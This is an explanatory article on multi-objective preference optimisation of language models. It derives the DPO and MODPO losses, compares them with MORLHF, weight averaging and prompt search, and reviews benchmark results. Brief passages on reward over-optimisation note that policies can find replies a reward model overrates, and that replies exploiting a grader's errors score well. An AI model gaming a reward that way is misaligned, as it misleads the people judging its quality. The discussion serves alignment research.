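# Multi-objective preference optimisation of language models, and why it does not carry over to discrete prompt search

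## Background: rewards, preferences, trade-offs and prompts

Multi-objective preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model to serve several aims at once, using people's judgements about which of two replies is better. This training changes the model's numerical weights. Discrete prompt search leaves the weights unchanged and looks for better text to put before the user's input. Both involve objectives, scores and trade-offs. However, the best-known training method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), mostly does not carry over to prompt search, because its rule for updating a model has no counterpart for a string of text.

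The usual example of conflicting aims is an assistant that should be both helpful and harmless. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses a separate set of human comparisons for each aim because the two often conflict. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One reply refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a full, well-organised answer. The second reply is more helpful and the first is more harmless, so neither is better overall until someone decides how much each aim counts.

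### From comparisons to a reward

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along the reply gives the probability of the whole reply $y$ to the input $x$:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x).$$

The model, viewed as a probability distribution over replies, is called a *policy*. Its parameters, written $\theta$, are the numbers (often billions of them) that determine these probabilities. The *gradient* of a quantity lists, for each parameter, how fast the quantity would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of a measure of error and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce that error. This works because the probabilities change smoothly as the parameters change.

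To get an error measure out of human comparisons, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It supposes that each reply has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring one reply to another depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two replies have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The reply with the higher reward has about a 73% chance if the gap is 1, and about 88% if it is 2. A *reward model* is a function, usually a neural network, whose parameters are fitted to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$ to a prompt $x$, training minimises the error $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$.

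The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every reply to a given input changes no prediction. The derivation below relies on this property, though it is a defect for some purposes.

The formula also assumes a single scale. If someone pooled equal numbers of helpfulness and safety judgements about the serial-killer question, each reply would get half the votes and the best fit would give both the same reward, even though annotators might agree entirely about which reply is more helpful and which is safer. Dai and colleagues avoid this by asking annotators to rank the same pairs twice, once for helpfulness and once for safety, and fitting a separate model to each set of rankings.

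### What training tries to maximise

With a reward in hand, one might train the policy to score as high as possible. The trouble is that a reward model is an estimate, and a policy under enough pressure will find replies that it overrates. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before preference training:

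$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The logarithm, averaged over replies that the policy itself produces, is the *KL divergence* from the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MODPO, calls this penalty crucial for keeping replies varied and for preventing the policy from over-optimising the reward in ways that reduce quality.

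The older way to optimise this objective is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model, uses it to score replies generated by the policy, and adjusts the policy towards replies that scored well. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) lists heavy computation and unstable training among RLHF's drawbacks.

### Direct preference optimisation in three steps

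*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) offers a shortcut, DPO, which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves and never fits a separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For a given input, define

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. A line of algebra turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$. So $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy: the reference model, with each reply's probability scaled up or down by the exponential of its reward.

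As a toy example, suppose the reference model gives the full answer to the serial-killer question with probability 0.8 and the refusal with probability 0.2. Let the harmlessness reward be 0 for the answer and 1 for the refusal, and let $\beta=0.5$. The new probabilities of the answer and the refusal are then proportional to $0.8$ and $0.2\,e^{2}\approx1.48$. Dividing by their sum, $Z\approx2.28$, gives 0.35 for the answer and 0.65 for the refusal. At $\beta=1$, which doubles the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the probability of refusal rises only to about 0.40.

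For a real model this recipe is useless as it stands, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply. The second step runs the formula backwards, to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Any reward function corresponds to an optimal policy, and one can recover the reward from that policy, up to an unknown constant that is the same for all replies to a given input. In the toy case, the log-ratio terms are about 0.59 for the refusal and −0.41 for the answer, so they differ by 1, as the rewards do.

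In the third step this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both replies in a comparison answer the same input, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains contains only probabilities that one can compute. Let the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, take the place of $\pi^{*}$, and write $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, the reward that the policy implies. The preferred reply's lead in implied reward is $m_\theta=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$, and the DPO loss is

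$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m_\theta)\big].$$

The gradient of the loss for one comparison is then

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

A gradient descent step raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front makes the step large when the policy ranks the pair incorrectly and small when it ranks them correctly.

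The derivation makes two assumptions. The first is that the best policy can be chosen from all probability distributions over replies, whether or not training can reach them. This is a tolerable idealisation for a large network whose parameters are all trainable. The second is that we can compute the quantities used in the loss, which are the probability of a given reply under both models and the gradient of that probability with respect to the parameters. MODPO keeps this construction but replaces DPO's single reward with a weighted sum of several.

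### Dominance, fronts and hypervolume

With two objectives, there is usually no best option, only options that nobody has reason to reject outright. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, most of them small and none recent, for two ways an assistant can fail to be helpful and harmless: refusing harmless requests and giving unsafe replies to harmful ones. Four of its results on the OR-Bench benchmark illustrate the trade-off. Lower is better in both columns.

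| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given an unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |

One option *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Qwen and Falcon both dominate Llama. Neither Qwen nor DeepSeek dominates the other, because DeepSeek refuses slightly fewer harmless requests but gives far more unsafe replies. No option dominates Falcon, because it scores zero on one objective. The *Pareto front* is the set of scores of the options that no other option dominates. Here it has three points, for Qwen, DeepSeek and Falcon.

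Dominance does not take into account how large a difference is. Most people would readily choose Qwen over DeepSeek, but both are non-dominated. Dominance also does not account for measurement error. Falcon is non-dominated because of a margin of 0.16 percentage points, and Al Hasan and Biswas found that counts of unsafe replies vary substantially with the language model used as the judge.

A method like MODPO produces a set of models, one for each choice of weights, and people usually compare two such sets by their *hypervolume*. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines this as the size of the region that a set dominates, out to a fixed *reference point* (unrelated to the reference model). With two objectives, each option spans a rectangle from its scores to the reference point, and the hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps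 once. A dominated option adds nothing, because its rectangle lies inside another. The hypervolume rises when a set moves closer to the true front or covers more of it, which is why people use it to grade fronts.

A hypervolume is hard to interpret without its reference point. With the reference point at 12% refusals and 30% unsafe replies, Qwen alone covers an area of about 334.2. Falcon adds 0.40, DeepSeek adds 0.16 and Llama adds nothing, for a total of about 334.8. With the reference point at 100% on both, DeepSeek adds about 38 and Falcon about 14.5, so their order flips although no model has changed. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns of this sensitivity and notes that an option beyond the reference point counts for zero.

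### Searching for a prompt

These definitions apply to any set of scored options, including different prompts for the same model, because they don't depend on parameters. An operator who cannot retrain an assistant can still write "answer fully unless the request would help someone cause harm" above every user message, count the unhelpful and harmful answers separately, and try another wording.

Discrete prompt search automates this. The search space consists of strings: an instruction, often with a few worked examples after it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering*, contrast it with the search for *soft prompts*, lists of numbers that go into the model in place of words and that gradient methods can tune. (Their survey abbreviates discrete prompt optimisation as "DPO", which is an unlucky clash and no more than that.)

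The simplest procedure is a loop. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) describes a clear early version, called Automatic Prompt Engineer. A language model, the *prompt writer*, reads a few examples of inputs with the desired outputs and proposes a batch of instructions that might have produced those outputs. The *task model*, which stays fixed, then runs with each instruction on a random sample of the training examples. A score function grades the replies, and the system keeps the best few per cent of instructions. The prompt writer can then produce variants of these for another round. At the end, the system returns the instruction with the highest score. Across 24 small language tasks, the selected instructions averaged 0.810 (leaving out the extremes), against 0.749 for instructions by human prompt engineers. Further rounds helped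 only marginally, so the system's default is a single round of proposals.

Later versions give the prompt writer more information. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which the prompt writer sees the current prompt and the examples on which it failed, then revises the prompt, for at most three rounds. The loop uses half of the 100 to 300 examples to find failures and the other half to choose among the revisions, with a separate test set for the final score. The split matters because choosing the best of many prompts by their scores on a small sample favours lucky prompts as well as good ones.

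With more than one objective, the loop can keep every prompt that no other prompt dominates. In *MO-CAPO*, Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026) do this for accuracy and running cost. They describe the task as expensive black-box optimisation, because you can only learn how good a prompt is by paying for calls to the task model and looking at the results. They add that a prompt that no other dominates on the development data may be dominated on new data.

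### How much of the model one can see

The methods one can use depend on one's access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access. White-box access includes the parameters' gradients and the freedom to fine-tune. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the internals, such as the log-probabilities of output tokens. Black-box access allows only sending text and reading the reply. DPO as derived above needs white-box access. Fine-tuning services fall somewhat between these categories, because the provider changes the parameters using data that customers upload, but the customers never see a gradient.

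Prompt search can run at every level of access to the model. According to *CAPO* (2025), early discrete methods needed gradients or token probabilities, while recent ones also work with black-box models. Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, point out that gradient-guided methods are not feasible for models available only through a provider's interface.

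The two score functions in Automatic Prompt Engineer show what the middle level adds. One checks whether the task model's reply matches the desired answer, which requires only text. The other uses the log-probability that the task model gives to the desired answer, so a prompt that makes this answer more likely scores higher even if the reply is still wrong. A provider may offer token probabilities without offering the probability of a reply the user chooses. OpenAI's API reference, for example, documents an option that returns log-probabilities only for the tokens of the reply the model produced. OpenAI also notes that support for parameters can differ between models, particularly the newer reasoning models.

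## How MODPO trains a model on several objectives

Like DPO, MODPO requires white-box access to the model. Zhou and colleagues designed MODPO to produce the same models as multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), an older method that uses reinforcement learning, but with less computation and more stable training.

### Multi-objective RLHF

MORLHF starts with a separate reward model for each of $n$ objectives. It then combines their rewards in a weighted sum, using a chosen weight vector $w=(w_1,\dots,w_n)$ whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. This is called *linear scalarisation*. Suppose that a full answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores 0.2 and 1.0. With equal weights, the refusal has the higher combined reward, 0.6 compared with 0.5. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7, the full answer has the higher reward, 0.66 compared with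 0.44.

The training objective is the same as for a single reward, with the weighted sum in its place:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,r_i(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The optimisation works as in RLHF, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Each round updates the policy, which must then generate new replies for the next round. PPO also trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward an unfinished reply will receive.

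This process produces one model for one weight vector. A developer who wants a range of trade-offs has to repeat the reinforcement learning for each one, but can reuse the reward models. Zhou and colleagues add that conflicts between objectives make an already unstable procedure worse.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, measured the computing time needed to cover eleven weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness with the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2-7B. MORLHF took 101.94 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), or a little over nine per model. Their own method, which trains a single model that reads the weighting from its prompt, took 8.95 hours in total.

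### Deriving the MODPO loss

Once someone has fixed the weights, the weighted sum is just another reward function. The exact solution for a single reward therefore applies to it unchanged. Let $\pi^{*}$ be the best policy for these weights. Running the solution backwards, as in DPO, gives

$$\sum_{i} w_i\,r_i(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

DPO would now put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. The obstacle is that nobody has comparisons that reflect the weighted sum. Annotators said which reply was more helpful, or which was more harmless, and the weights came later. MODPO therefore takes the comparisons for one objective, $k$, and assumes only that they follow the Bradley-Terry formula for that objective's own reward:

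$$P_k(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1)-r_k(x,y_2)\big).$$

The next step is to isolate $r_k$. The weighted sum consists of $w_k r_k$ plus the contributions of the other objectives. Moving those contributions to the other side and dividing by $w_k$ gives

$$r_k(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{w_k}\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\frac{\beta}{w_k}\log Z(x)-\frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{i\neq k}w_i\,r_i(x,y).$$

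The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two such rewards, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels, as it does in DPO. Comparisons for a single objective are enough for this cancellation.

Two substitutions turn the result into something trainable. The policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, replaces the unknown optimum $\pi^{*}$, and learned reward models replace the true rewards of the other objectives. Write $\ell_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the log-ratio of a reply $y$. For a comparison in which $y_w$ beat $y_l$ on objective $k$ (the subscript in $y_w$ stands for "winner" and has nothing to do with the weights), define

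$$h_\theta=\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l),\qquad \Delta_i=r_i(x,y_w)-r_i(x,y_l).$$

The first quantity is the *log-ratio gap*. It measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the winner, relative to the reference model. The second is the winner's lead on objective $i$ according to that objective's reward model, and it is negative if the winner is worse. The MODPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\,h_\theta-\frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{i\neq k}w_i\,\Delta_i\right)\right].$$

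The MODPO loss differs from the DPO loss in two ways. First, it replaces $\beta$ with $\beta/w_k$, because the policy's log-ratio now represents the whole weighted sum, in which a unit of $r_k$ counts for only $w_k$. Dividing by $w_k$ converts the log-ratio back into the units of $r_k$, the reward that predicts the annotators' choices. Second, it adds a *margin*, which subtracts the other objectives' contribution to the gap. If $w_k$ is 1 and the other weights are 0, the margin vanishes and the loss reduces to the DPO loss.

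Zhou and colleagues prove that any reward function for objective $k$ can be represented in this form by some policy, up to a constant for each input. MODPO adds two lines of code to DPO. Training has two stages. The first fits the reward models for the margin, which are reused for every weight vector. The second minimises the loss once per weight vector. This second stage needs no value function and no new replies from the policy, because it trains on existing comparisons.

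### The gradient and a worked pair

Write $u$ for the argument of the sigmoid. The gradient of the loss for one comparison is

$$-\frac{\beta}{w_k}\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The bracket is the same as in DPO, so a step still moves the parameters in the direction that makes the winner more probable and the loser less so. The reference model's probabilities and the margin do not depend on $\theta$, so they affect only the size of the step, through the factor $\sigma(-u)$, which lies between 0 and 1.

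For a pair with a log-ratio gap of 2, $\beta=0.1$ and two objectives weighted 0.5 each, the first term of $u$ is $(0.1/0.5)\times2=0.4$. A gap of 2 means that the policy's odds of producing the winner rather than the loser are $e^2\approx7.4$ times the reference model's. The two weights in the margin cancel, so the margin equals the winner's lead on the other objective.

| Winner's score on the other objective | Argument $u$ | Push $\sigma(-u)$ |
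|---|---|---|
| Worse by 1.5 | $0.4+1.5=1.9$ | 0.13 |
| Equal | $0.4$ | 0.40 |
| Better by 1.5 | $0.4-1.5=-1.1$ | 0.75 |

The same helpfulness comparison thus produces a step almost six times as large when the more helpful reply is also the safer one. In the last row, the push stays above one half until the log-ratio gap reaches 7.5. At that point, the policy's odds of producing the winner rather than the loser are about 1,800 times the reference model's.

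For one labelled comparison, the margin can shrink the step but never reverse it. That may look like a flaw, since a reply that is slightly more helpful and far more dangerous ought to become less probable. Part of the answer is that the pairs on which the objectives agree dominate the training, and a model that learns from them learns harmlessness as well as helpfulness. The rest comes from disagreement among annotators. Suppose a fraction $p$ of them prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ on objective $k$. Averaging the gradient over their labels, with $u$ computed as if $y_1$ were the winner, gives

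$$-\frac{\beta}{w_k}\,\big(p-\sigma(u)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big].$$

The average step can raise or lower the probability of $y_1$. Suppose 60% of annotators find $y_1$ more helpful ($p=0.6$), but it scores 1.5 lower on harmlessness. With equal weights and a policy still identical to the reference model, $u$ is 1.5 and $\sigma(u)$ is 0.82. Since 0.6 is less than 0.82, the average step lowers the probability of $y_1$. The average step is zero when $\sigma(u)=p$. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds and the reward models are accurate, $\beta$ times the log-ratio gap then equals the gap in weighted reward, as the MORLHF objective requires.

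The balance also explains how the same loss can be used when no objective comes with comparisons, for example when every reward is a rule. Zhou and colleagues label pairs of replies at random and put all the real rewards into the margin. Random labels carry no information about the replies, so $p=0.5$ for every pair and the steps balance at $u=0$, where the log-ratio gap matches the weighted rewards alone.

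Any function that scores a finished reply can supply the margin, even one without a gradient. The bracket, however, requires the derivative of the policy's log-probabilities with respect to the policy's parameters.

Small values of $w_k$ cause trouble because $1/w_k$ multiplies both terms in the sigmoid. Suppose the same pair is used with $w_k=0.05$ and a weight of 0.95 on the other objective. If the winner is worse by 1.5 on that objective, $u$ is 32.5 and the push is effectively zero. If the winner is better by 1.5, $u$ is −24.5 and the push is effectively 1. The factor $\beta/w_k$ has also grown from 0.2 to 2, so each comparison either has almost no effect or is applied at ten times the former strength, depending almost entirely on the other objective's reward model. At $w_k=0$ the loss is undefined because it divides by zero.

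In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the harmlessness comparisons with ordinary DPO and used its implied reward as the margin. That model is already the right one for the end point, where helpfulness has a weight of 0, so it needs no further training. Where both objectives have comparisons, a developer can also swap their roles and take the more heavily weighted one as $k$. Zhou and colleagues compared three set-ups that differed in which objective supplied the margin and in the form of its reward model, and none was consistently better than the others.

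### The 2023 experiments

The original experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from the first LLaMA generation, so they are now mainly of historical interest. They covered two tasks, safety and long-form question answering. The safety task used a 10,000-example subset of BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, with separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The question-answering task used QA-Feedback, in which a model answers from Wikipedia passages. QA-Feedback has one set of overall preferences and three sets of marked errors, for irrelevance, factual mistakes and missing information. Pairing the overall preferences with each kind of error in turn gave three two-objective problems.

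In the safety task, $w$ was the weight on helpfulness, set to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. In question answering, it was the weight on overall preference, set to 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1. In one sample, a user asked for the home address of the Secretary of State. The model with $w=1$ gave a name and a private address, the model with $w=0.4$ gave a public office address, and the model with $w=0.1$ declined.

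Intermediate weights did not always produce a sensible compromise. When a user asked how to sell drugs, the reply at $w=0.4$ opened with a refusal and then recommended researching the local market. In question answering, some models with a low $w$ copied the passages word for word, which avoids factual errors but does not improve the answers.

MORLHF was the main baseline. Another baseline, best-of-$n$, leaves the model unchanged, samples $n$ replies and returns the one with the highest weighted reward. The authors used $n=64$ for the stronger drift penalty, $\beta=0.5$, and $n=128$, the most their resources allowed, for $\beta=0.1$. The safety task had two further baselines built from DPO. DPO soups averages the parameters of separately trained models, and DPO loss weighting uses a weighted sum of the datasets' DPO losses.

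For the cleanest comparison, labels from two existing reward models replaced the human labels in the safety data. The reward models then counted as the true objectives in both training and grading. MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's at both values of $\beta$, and better than those of the two DPO variants. MODPO did better on helpfulness, while MORLHF was slightly ahead on harmlessness. The MODPO paper suggests that harmlessness is easy to achieve with reinforcement learning because refusing is enough. MODPO's lead was clearer at $\beta=0.5$, but its models had also drifted a little further from the reference model.

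In the experiments with real human labels, GPT-4 graded replies for harmlessness and GPT-3.5 graded them for helpfulness, because GPT-4's content policy did not allow it to grade the helpfulness of replies to harmful prompts. MODPO again had the better Pareto front. It also beat MORLHF on all three question-answering problems, but that evidence is weaker because the reward models that guided the training also graded the results, so replies that exploited their errors would have scored well.

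The saving in computation was large and consistent:

| GPU hours to train one model | MODPO | MORLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Long-form question answering | 9.4 | 34.0 |

At these rates, training six safety models takes about 24 GPU hours with MODPO and 83 with MORLHF. MODPO uses less compute per model but still trains one model for each weight vector, so a fine grid of weights still takes a lot of compute. With three objectives and weights in steps of one third, there are already ten weight vectors.

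Zhou and colleagues tried that grid on QA-Feedback. One test combined relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. None of these rewards comes from comparisons, so they used the random-label trick. They noticed that copying from the source passages satisfies both accuracy and completeness, which leaves nearly a two-objective problem, so a second test replaced completeness with overall preference. MODPO's front dominated MORLHF's in both tests, by a large margin in the second.

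The MODPO paper lists four limitations. Its experiments relied on automatic graders with no human evaluation, covered at most three objectives, and left out harder tasks such as multi-turn conversations and mathematical reasoning. The method also assumes that a weighted sum can represent what people want, which may be false.

### MODPO as a baseline since then

Later researchers have mostly used MODPO as a baseline, but some results labelled "MODPO" come from a different algorithm. The clearest case is *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which trains a separate model to rewrite the replies of other models. Its comparison lists "MODPO" at 405.9 GPU hours, with an average win rate of 69.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. But its description of the baselines shows that the researchers ran controllable DPO (CDPO), which writes the desired level of each objective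 into the prompt and trains the model to comply. CDPO has no margin from other objectives' reward models, so neither figure is evidence about the method of Zhou and colleagues.

Other comparisons change the setting. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) restricts MODPO to a "one-time parameter adaptation" to match its own method, which intervenes in a model while it runs and needs no further training. The paper reports results better than or comparable to MODPO's on BeaverTails and Anthropic's data. This comparison is relevant to someone who can adapt a model only once, but it does not test the front that MODPO produces when it trains a model for every weight vector.

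Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, ran what was essentially MODPO. They used a public reward model, ArmoRM, for the margin, with $\beta=0.2$ and a weight $w_k$ of 0.5. Their printed formula mistakenly multiplies the margin by $\beta/w_k$. This may be only a typographical error, but code that followed the formula would have given the margin 40% of its proper size.

They measured win rates on general instruction-following benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, starting from the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MODPO reached 52.8% against 41.5% for DPO. SimPO, a single-objective relative of DPO that needs no reference model, reached 56.1%, and their own multi-objective method reached 58.5%. With the 14-billion-parameter version, MODPO lost its advantage over DPO (55.7% against 56.4%), although it still led by two points on another benchmark, Arena-Hard. A single win rate measures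 only whether the replies got better overall, so these results don't show how well MODPO trades one objective for another, which is its purpose.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the most informative recent test of MODPO in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*. They used the official code with equal weights, and they print the loss correctly. In one experiment they trained a Llama-3 model on safety and helpfulness data together. The table gives the share of harmless replies to harmful requests and the win rate for helpfulness. Higher is better for both.

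| Method | Harmless replies | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.73% | 50.00% |
| DPO | 56.15% | 71.05% |
| MODPO | 69.42% | 75.03% |
| RSDPO-W | 94.03% | 70.06% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.00% | 69.06% |
| MORA | 96.54% | 79.13% |

MODPO dominates plain DPO. Neither RSDPO-W nor MO-ODPO dominates MODPO, which is five or six points ahead of them on helpfulness but about 25 points behind on harmlessness. Huang and colleagues average the two scores, which makes MODPO look weak beside the other two methods. The test also covers only one of the models MODPO can produce, the one trained with equal weights. A larger weight on harmlessness would probably have moved MODPO's scores towards those of the other two, but the equal-weight result doesn't show how much helpfulness it would have lost.

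Only MORA, Huang and colleagues' own method, beats MODPO on both objectives, and it does so by changing the data. They argue that the usual limit on safety and helpfulness comes from the prompts. On purely harmful prompts, over 30% of their starting model's replies received the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling more replies per prompt did not help. When they chose DPO training pairs from 16, 32 and 64 sampled replies per prompt, the resulting models were more than 99% harmless, but their helpfulness win rate stayed between 53% and 55%. Reweighting the objectives cannot teach a model to write a safe and useful reply if the prompt does not allow one.

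MORA therefore merges a harmful request with an unrelated harmless one, so that a good reply can refuse the first and answer the second. A language model writes four versions of each merged prompt, and the model under training answers each version eight times. MORA discards any version whose replies are all safe or all unsafe. From the rest, it keeps the version with the widest gap between its highest-scoring safe reply and its lowest-scoring unsafe reply. Those two replies become a training pair for ordinary DPO.

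The comparison somewhat favours MORA. Llama-Guard-3-8B, the safety classifier that sorted MORA's training replies, also judged the harmlessness of every method in the final test. MORA was also trained on 5,856 new prompts that were not in MODPO's training data. Since the comparison did not include a version of MODPO trained on the merged prompts, the result does not show that MODPO's loss is worse.

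In the same paper's harder tests, models learned helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness one after another. MODPO's average over the three beat DPO's by 1.0 to 8.3 points in all four combinations of model and dataset. It scored well below MORA each time. It also scored 8 to 11 points below OrthAlign, which confines the updates for different objectives to separate directions in parameter space.

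*OrthAlign* (2025), which introduced that method, reports a much worse result for a baseline labelled MODPO. This baseline gave harmless replies 48.46% of the time, compared with 46.73% for the starting model and 71.24% for DPO, though its helpfulness win rate was higher than DPO's (67.95% against 60.24%). These figures are weaker evidence than the 2026 results because they alone do not establish which implementation or weights produced them. Adding OrthAlign's restriction on the updates raised the baseline to 79.32% harmless replies and a 71.02% helpfulness win rate. That gain came from changing how the parameters move, while the comparisons and objectives stayed the same.

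## What the weights are applied to, and which trade-offs they can reach

MODPO applies the weight vector to rewards. Other methods apply it to training losses, the parameters of already trained models, or the log-probabilities of individual tokens. Equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness can therefore produce four different models. The methods also need different kinds of access to the model.

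| What the weights multiply | Models to train | What it takes to try new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards (MODPO, MORLHF) | One per weight vector | Gradients and a new training run |
| Losses (DPO loss weighting) | One per weight vector | Gradients and a new training run |
| Parameters ("soups") | One per objective, all from the same starting model | Reading and writing the parameters, but no gradients |
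| Token log-probabilities (multi-objective decoding) | One per objective, all with the same tokenizer | Every model's token probabilities while the reply is being written |

A tokenizer splits text into tokens. The requirements in the last two rows come from *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024). For the earlier grid of ten weight vectors over three objectives, the first two rows require ten models and the last two require three.

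### Weighting losses

DPO loss weighting, one of the baselines in the MODPO experiments, trains on the comparisons for both objectives at once and minimises

$$w_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_1)+w_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_2).$$

It needs no reward models, but it does need comparisons for every objective, whereas MODPO needs them for only one.

The formula looks like a weighted sum of rewards, but it has a different solution. Suppose both datasets contain the same pair of replies. A fraction $p_1$ of annotators prefers $y_1$ on the first objective, and a fraction $p_2$ prefers it on the second. Training settles where the average step is zero. With $h$ for the log-ratio gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$, and $\Delta_i$ for the lead of $y_1$ on reward $i$, the two methods settle at

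$$\text{loss weighting: }\;\sigma(\beta h)=w_1p_1+w_2p_2,\qquad \text{MODPO: }\;\beta h=w_1\Delta_1+w_2\Delta_2.$$

Loss weighting averages the annotators' votes, while MODPO averages the underlying rewards. Once 99% of annotators prefer a reply, improving it further barely changes the vote. Suppose the reward for $y_1$ is 5 higher than for $y_2$ on helpfulness and 1 lower on harmlessness, so 99.3% of annotators prefer $y_1$ on helpfulness and 26.9% prefer it on harmlessness. With weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on harmlessness, the weighted reward gap is $1.5-0.7=0.8$, so MODPO makes $y_1$ more probable relative to $y_2$. The weighted vote for $y_1$ is only 48.6%, so loss weighting makes it slightly less probable.

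Zhou and colleagues suggest instead that MODPO gets better results because loss weighting has to learn two objectives at once from two noisy datasets. Both explanations may be right.

### Averaging parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one specialist model per objective and then average the specialists' parameters:

$$\theta=\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i.$$

The DPO soups in the MODPO experiments apply the same idea to specialist models trained with DPO. Switching to new weights takes almost no compute, and the result is a single model of the usual size.

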